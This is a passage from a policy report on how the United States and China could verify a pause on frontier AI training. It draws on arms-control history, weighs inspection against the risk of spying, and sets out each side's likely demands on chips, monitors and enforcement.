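Gan argues that countries have less time to respond to secret work as compute grows, and secret improvements in algorithms could also make that time shrink faster. In Gan's main example, monitoring stops being worthwhile once a country has less than about seven months to respond. In the models of a pause, a one-third to one-half chance of detection might deter cheating. If algorithms did improve in secret, monitoring would have to achieve that chance at smaller sites and over shorter periods.

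A late pause would also have to cover more activities. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models. By then, companies would have spread more chips around the world, and governments might have built large secret sites. Scher and colleagues think such sites probably did not exist in 2025.

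Governments could at first verify an early pause with satellites, sales records and interviews, then add monitoring devices as engineers finished them. A late pause would require reliable devices from the first day. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. The two countries could start with one data centre each, where engineers from one side would try to hide a training run from the other side's meters.

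## What assurances each side would require

A verified pause would require each government to let its main rival inspect its data centres. Arms-control history suggests that this consent is harder to get than the verification technology. Washington would probably want more access than Beijing would grant. Beijing would want concessions on chips, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to making some of them harder to offer.

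### Why inspection is costly

Rivals in an arms race spend heavily and often end up roughly where they began, so they should often prefer to agree on limits, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a problem with inspections. A state could remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors would also learn things that would help their own government in a war or a renewed arms race.

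In one model of arms control, one state can arm in secret and the other monitors it. A deal requires enough access that the monitoring state would probably catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, no deal is possible, even if both states would be better off with one. The minimum access needed rises when cheating would work quickly or greatly change the balance of power. The maximum access a deal can survive falls when other secrets are close to whatever the inspectors need to see. The model implies that if inspection revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

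The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships without inspectors, because the ships took years to build in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Those limits would have required inspectors, who might have discovered that some British stocks of war material were dangerously low.

Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt. A Chinese refusal to open a data centre would be just as hard to interpret.

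*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI and adds a distinction from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Technologies differ in how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and in how widely the economy and the armed forces use them. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. Nuclear energy is in between, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb but contains few other secrets. This helps explain why many states have accepted inspectors there.

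AI does badly on both counts. Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail for this reason, and suggest that states limit how they use such technologies instead of whether they possess them. This favours bans on particular uses, even though those uses are hard to observe.

### Data centres and model weights

Their pessimism is more justified for model weights than for data centres. A large data centre is a recognisable building with a measurable power supply, but the same chips may serve customers, a laboratory's research and an intelligence agency. Daley notes that an inspector checking a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

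Inspections would probably worry the two countries for different reasons. American laboratories would worry that Chinese inspectors might learn their training methods. In China, inspectors might find out which chips were smuggled and which foreign partners supplied the rest, and Washington could use that information to tighten its export controls. The inspectors would also see how well Huawei's chips work. Beijing could therefore have reason to refuse inspections even if it had stopped every large training run.

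Model weights are less suitable for inspection than chips. A model with two trillion parameters takes up two to four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so inspectors could not confirm that a laboratory had deleted every copy. Giving them access to the weights would also risk theft, and stolen weights are a working model, whereas someone who steals a missile blueprint must still build the missile. An agreement would do better to limit the use of chips and keep inspectors away from the weights.

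In the illustrative model of a pause, deterring the leader from cheating required a higher chance of detection than deterring the follower. American laboratories might therefore have to be more open than Chinese ones, although they have more advanced methods to protect.

Better technology will not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that the information a state uses to monitor an agreement can also give it a military advantage. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to withhold data, opponents of the agreement cite the resulting doubt, and satisfying them requires more intrusive checks, which renew the fear. AI may speed up the loop, because future systems could extract secrets from records that seemed harmless when a government handed them over.

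### Missiles, nuclear tests and germs

The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the problem in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Satellites could not reliably track mobile launchers, so verifying compliance required inspectors. In the first round of talks, the Americans proposed access to nearly any missile site at any time. They later decided they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology and radar.

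The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep inspectors at the gates of one missile factory in the other country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20. An X-ray scanner examined just enough of each missile leaving the factory to tell the two types apart. Inspectors also watched the two countries destroy 2,692 missiles and made a limited number of short-notice visits to declared sites each year. For AI, the equivalent of the scanner would be a meter at the edge of a data centre that reported only whether a large training run was under way.

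The INF inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. By American accounts, Russia only later began developing the missile that led Washington to leave the treaty. Inspections of a pause should therefore last as long as the pause.

Seismic monitoring does not require access to a test site. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake makes blocks of rock slide past each other, so distant stations record different patterns of waves. Small events are harder to classify. According to Daley, in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two countries did not settle this or their other differences, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

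Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban stressed that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of a compute cap could similarly argue that small hidden data centres, which are a real weakness, are a fatal one.

Joint experiments made it easier to agree on limits to nuclear testing. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later the countries ratified a 1974 treaty capping the size of tests. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing monitoring methods for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but its monitoring network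 detected North Korea's first test in 2006. AI training runs produce no signal that stations thousands of kilometres away could record, so monitors would have to be much closer.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military cause only in 1992. Western governments learned much of what they knew from defectors, the first of whom arrived in 1989.

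A hidden AI project could similarly be disguised as a cloud company, which has a legitimate reason to own thousands of chips. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft protocol. Daley mentions disputes over commercial confidentiality and export controls, which would also arise with AI.

### China and foreign inspectors

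China has accepted foreign inspectors when the rules limited what they could see. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected some Chinese civilian nuclear sites since around 1990. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring the agency's stronger inspection protocol into force, though all five choose which sites to offer for inspection. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have visited Chinese sites hundreds of times.

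China has been much less willing to admit inspectors who might choose their own targets or assign blame. In the 1996 test-ban negotiations, it secured a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council must approve an on-site inspection. In 2021 it let a World Health Organization team visit Wuhan to study the origins of COVID-19 but withheld raw data on early cases. It later rejected a plan that included laboratory audits.

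A frontier AI laboratory is more like the Wuhan laboratories than a nuclear power station, because it is politically sensitive and does a lot of unrelated work. Beijing would therefore be more likely to accept meters at declared data centres than inspectors who could enter any laboratory. Several people told Graylin in Shanghai, unprompted, that they would support an IAEA-style standard for safety evaluation. However, Graylin and colleagues were describing shared tests, which are much less intrusive than inspections.

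### Washington's probable list

American officials have not published the checks they would want in a pause, so their list is an inference from their complaints about China.

American politicians would probably want an inventory of all China's advanced chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the Chip Security Act, targets smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Politicians who want to track each chip America sells would be unlikely to accept a pause without knowing where China's other chips were.

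Washington would also want to detect hidden and military projects, because its main objection to a pause is that China would not stop. This may be the hardest demand to meet. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack. China would have the same reason to exclude its military data centres, and the Pentagon would be very unlikely to open its own.

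The United States has said it wants distillation and smuggling to end, though nobody in the administration has made this a condition for a pause. A White House memorandum published before the May summit accused mainly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In March the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. China's commerce ministry replies that many AI companies use distillation, the Los Angeles Times reports. The two sides would therefore first have to agree on what to ban.

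Finally, Washington would need to detect a violation early enough to react. Daley observes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

### Beijing's probable list

Some of Beijing's wishes are better documented, although most of the people describing them do not speak for the government. Graylin's contacts most often asked Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. They did not ask for Huawei's removal, because the company regards its listing as permanent. They also wanted access to TSMC's factories. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI talks. They doubt that China would accept case-by-case American approval in place of fair market access.

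The Chinese government has been most explicit about its concern that American chips could allow hidden access. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with export controls. It demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). It also claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature.

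Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The regulator is not known to have found a backdoor, and its complaint suited the Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy domestic chips. The fear of backdoors was still reasonable, because American politicians were openly proposing ways to track chips. In 2026, according to the Fudan researchers, the American testing requirement for H200s increased Chinese concern about tampering.

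Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the version a House committee passed in March did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable, relying on a press release from the House's China committee, reports that the bill requires location verification. Both could be true if companies can verify a chip's location without new hardware.

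Some proposals for verifying a pause rely on security features inside chips. An American law that uses such features to enforce export controls could make a pause harder to verify. If China first encounters the features this way, it will have good reason to distrust them in a treaty, because a hidden off switch could decide the outcome late in a race.

Chinese sources have partly stated a demand for equal inspection of American laboratories. In a September post, the Chinese state broadcaster called for American companies to follow the same rules, and in *AI Safety in China* the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong makes reciprocity her first principle. Neither mentioned Chinese inspectors at OpenAI, but a pause that opened only Chinese sites to inspection would clearly violate both principles.

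Beijing's objections to American "hegemony" suggest that it wants to avoid permanent inferiority. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to stop the other from establishing "a tech chokepoint" over it. A pause with no end date, combined with chip controls, would give the United States such a chokepoint over China.

China would also want a promise that survives a change of president, though this too is an inference. Graylin's contacts, who doubted American promises, often said that AI diplomacy has no one with Henry Kissinger's standing on both sides. Graylin adds that the United States lacks a political coalition that could sustain an arrangement. A treaty would help only a little, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties before.

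### Ways to narrow the gap

The host worries that a monitor will steal secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it. Jointly built devices could address both fears. Engineers from both countries could build 100 identical monitors, and each side could dismantle 20 chosen at random. If one side had rigged ten of the 100, the other would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the monitors were outside the chips, neither side would need to trust Nvidia or Huawei. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to see what such a system has collected, kept and passed on, but admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

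The two sides could use inspectors from third countries, who would report only whether each side was complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if each side trusts the inspectors to report cheating and to keep the rival government out of the inspections. The CIA reportedly used the inspections in Iraq to spy, which is a bad precedent. Qualified inspectors would also be hard to find, because most people who can judge a frontier training run work for companies in the United States or China. Third-country staff would be more useful for counting chips and guarding seals.

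The two governments could begin exchanging data without site visits. Each would list its data centres and chips, encrypt each entry separately and give the encrypted list to the other. The recipient could not read the entries, and the sender could no longer change them. The recipient would then choose entries at random, receive only those keys and check the entries. If 5% of the entries on a long list were false, 45 random checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. The method would miss sites that a government left off its list. It would also depend on political relations. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty's data exchanges and inspections in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine.

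Washington could also relax its restrictions in stages as China met agreed conditions. Graylin suggests a reversible trial in which Washington removes a few less sensitive companies from its blacklists. He acknowledges the objection that this would give China real capability in return for goodwill. Washington could answer that objection by requiring each company to accept a meter at one of its data centres.

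Chips would be a riskier first concession, because nobody can take them back after delivery. Congress may also rule out some sales. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would increase congressional oversight of chip exports, and that the Match Act would make allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in January that would ban exports of the most powerful chips to countries such as China and let Congress block licences for other chips by joint resolution. A president could veto such a resolution but could not license exports that the law bans. None of the bills is reported to restrict removals from the blacklists, so removals, the concession that Graylin's contacts most wanted,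 may also be the easiest for a president to make.

Each country could also keep its chips, staff and unfinished models ready, so that it could resume development if the other cheated. This would address China's doubts about future American presidents better than a legal promise, because China would not have to rely on American good faith. But the United States, with far more compute, would restart faster. A cheater could also use the idle chips, so they would need seals that showed immediately if anyone broke them.

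### Enforcement at home

Neither government has shown that it could hold its own developers to a long pause. Washington's June order against Anthropic's models covered only access by foreign nationals. Halting domestic training for several years would probably require a new law, because companies could challenge a weaker order in court. The government would also depend on companies knowing what their own systems were doing. OpenAI took a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which would be too slow if a pause came late.

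Some treaty drafts depend on politically independent regulators, which China does not have. *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and rely on regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the finance company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. Beijing can evidently stop a powerful company quickly, but its regulators act when the leadership wants them to.

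Local officials are another weak point because they have reasons to protect a laboratory in their area. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

A workable treaty could ask Beijing to provide central inspection teams with authority over local governments, and have foreign inspectors work alongside them, much as the IAEA already works in China with nuclear agencies that answer to ministries. This arrangement could catch a dishonest laboratory or province, but not a national leadership that decided to cheat, because the same central control would help it keep a project secret.

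The US government would find it harder than China's to compel companies, but a free press and employees who speak out would make a secret national project harder to hide. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials saw this openness as a disadvantage during the Cold War, which is why they favoured cooperative monitoring and the Soviet Union resisted it. On AI, the United States would probably favour such monitoring and China would probably resist it.

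### Which demands suit which pause

| Side | Assurance | Basis | Early pause | Late pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Full chip inventory | Inferred | Large sites may be enough | Essential |
| Washington | Detection of hidden or military projects | Inferred | Satellites and intelligence may be enough | Essential |
| Washington | End to distillation and smuggling | Aim stated, condition inferred | Gradual progress may be enough | Essential |
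| Washington | Time to react | Inferred | Many months available | Perhaps only weeks |
| Beijing | No permanent inferiority | Inferred | An end date may be enough | Essential |
| Beijing | Relief from controls or listings | Stated by unofficial contacts | Strong inducement | Too slow to change the balance |
| Beijing | No hidden access through American chips | Concern stated by a regulator | Chinese or tested chips may be enough | Essential |
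| Beijing | Equal inspection of American laboratories | Principle stated, inspections inferred | Equal reporting may be enough | Essential |
| Beijing | Promise that survives a change of president | Inferred | Essential if the pause is long | Essential, with capacity to resume |

Washington's list is mostly designed for a late pause, when a single hidden project could be decisive. If Washington insisted on the whole list early, it would be asking China to reveal a great deal to prevent a danger that many American officials still doubt. Beijing's request for relief from listings suits an early pause, when there is time to trade concessions.

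In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the minimum level of access rises as the race goes on, because cheating would succeed faster and have larger effects. The maximum probably falls, because training methods would be more valuable to steal and data centres more tempting to sabotage. At some point there may be no level of access both governments could accept. They would have a better chance of agreeing on inspections late in the race if they had installed jointly built monitors during an early pause, or under a smaller agreement on declared data centres.
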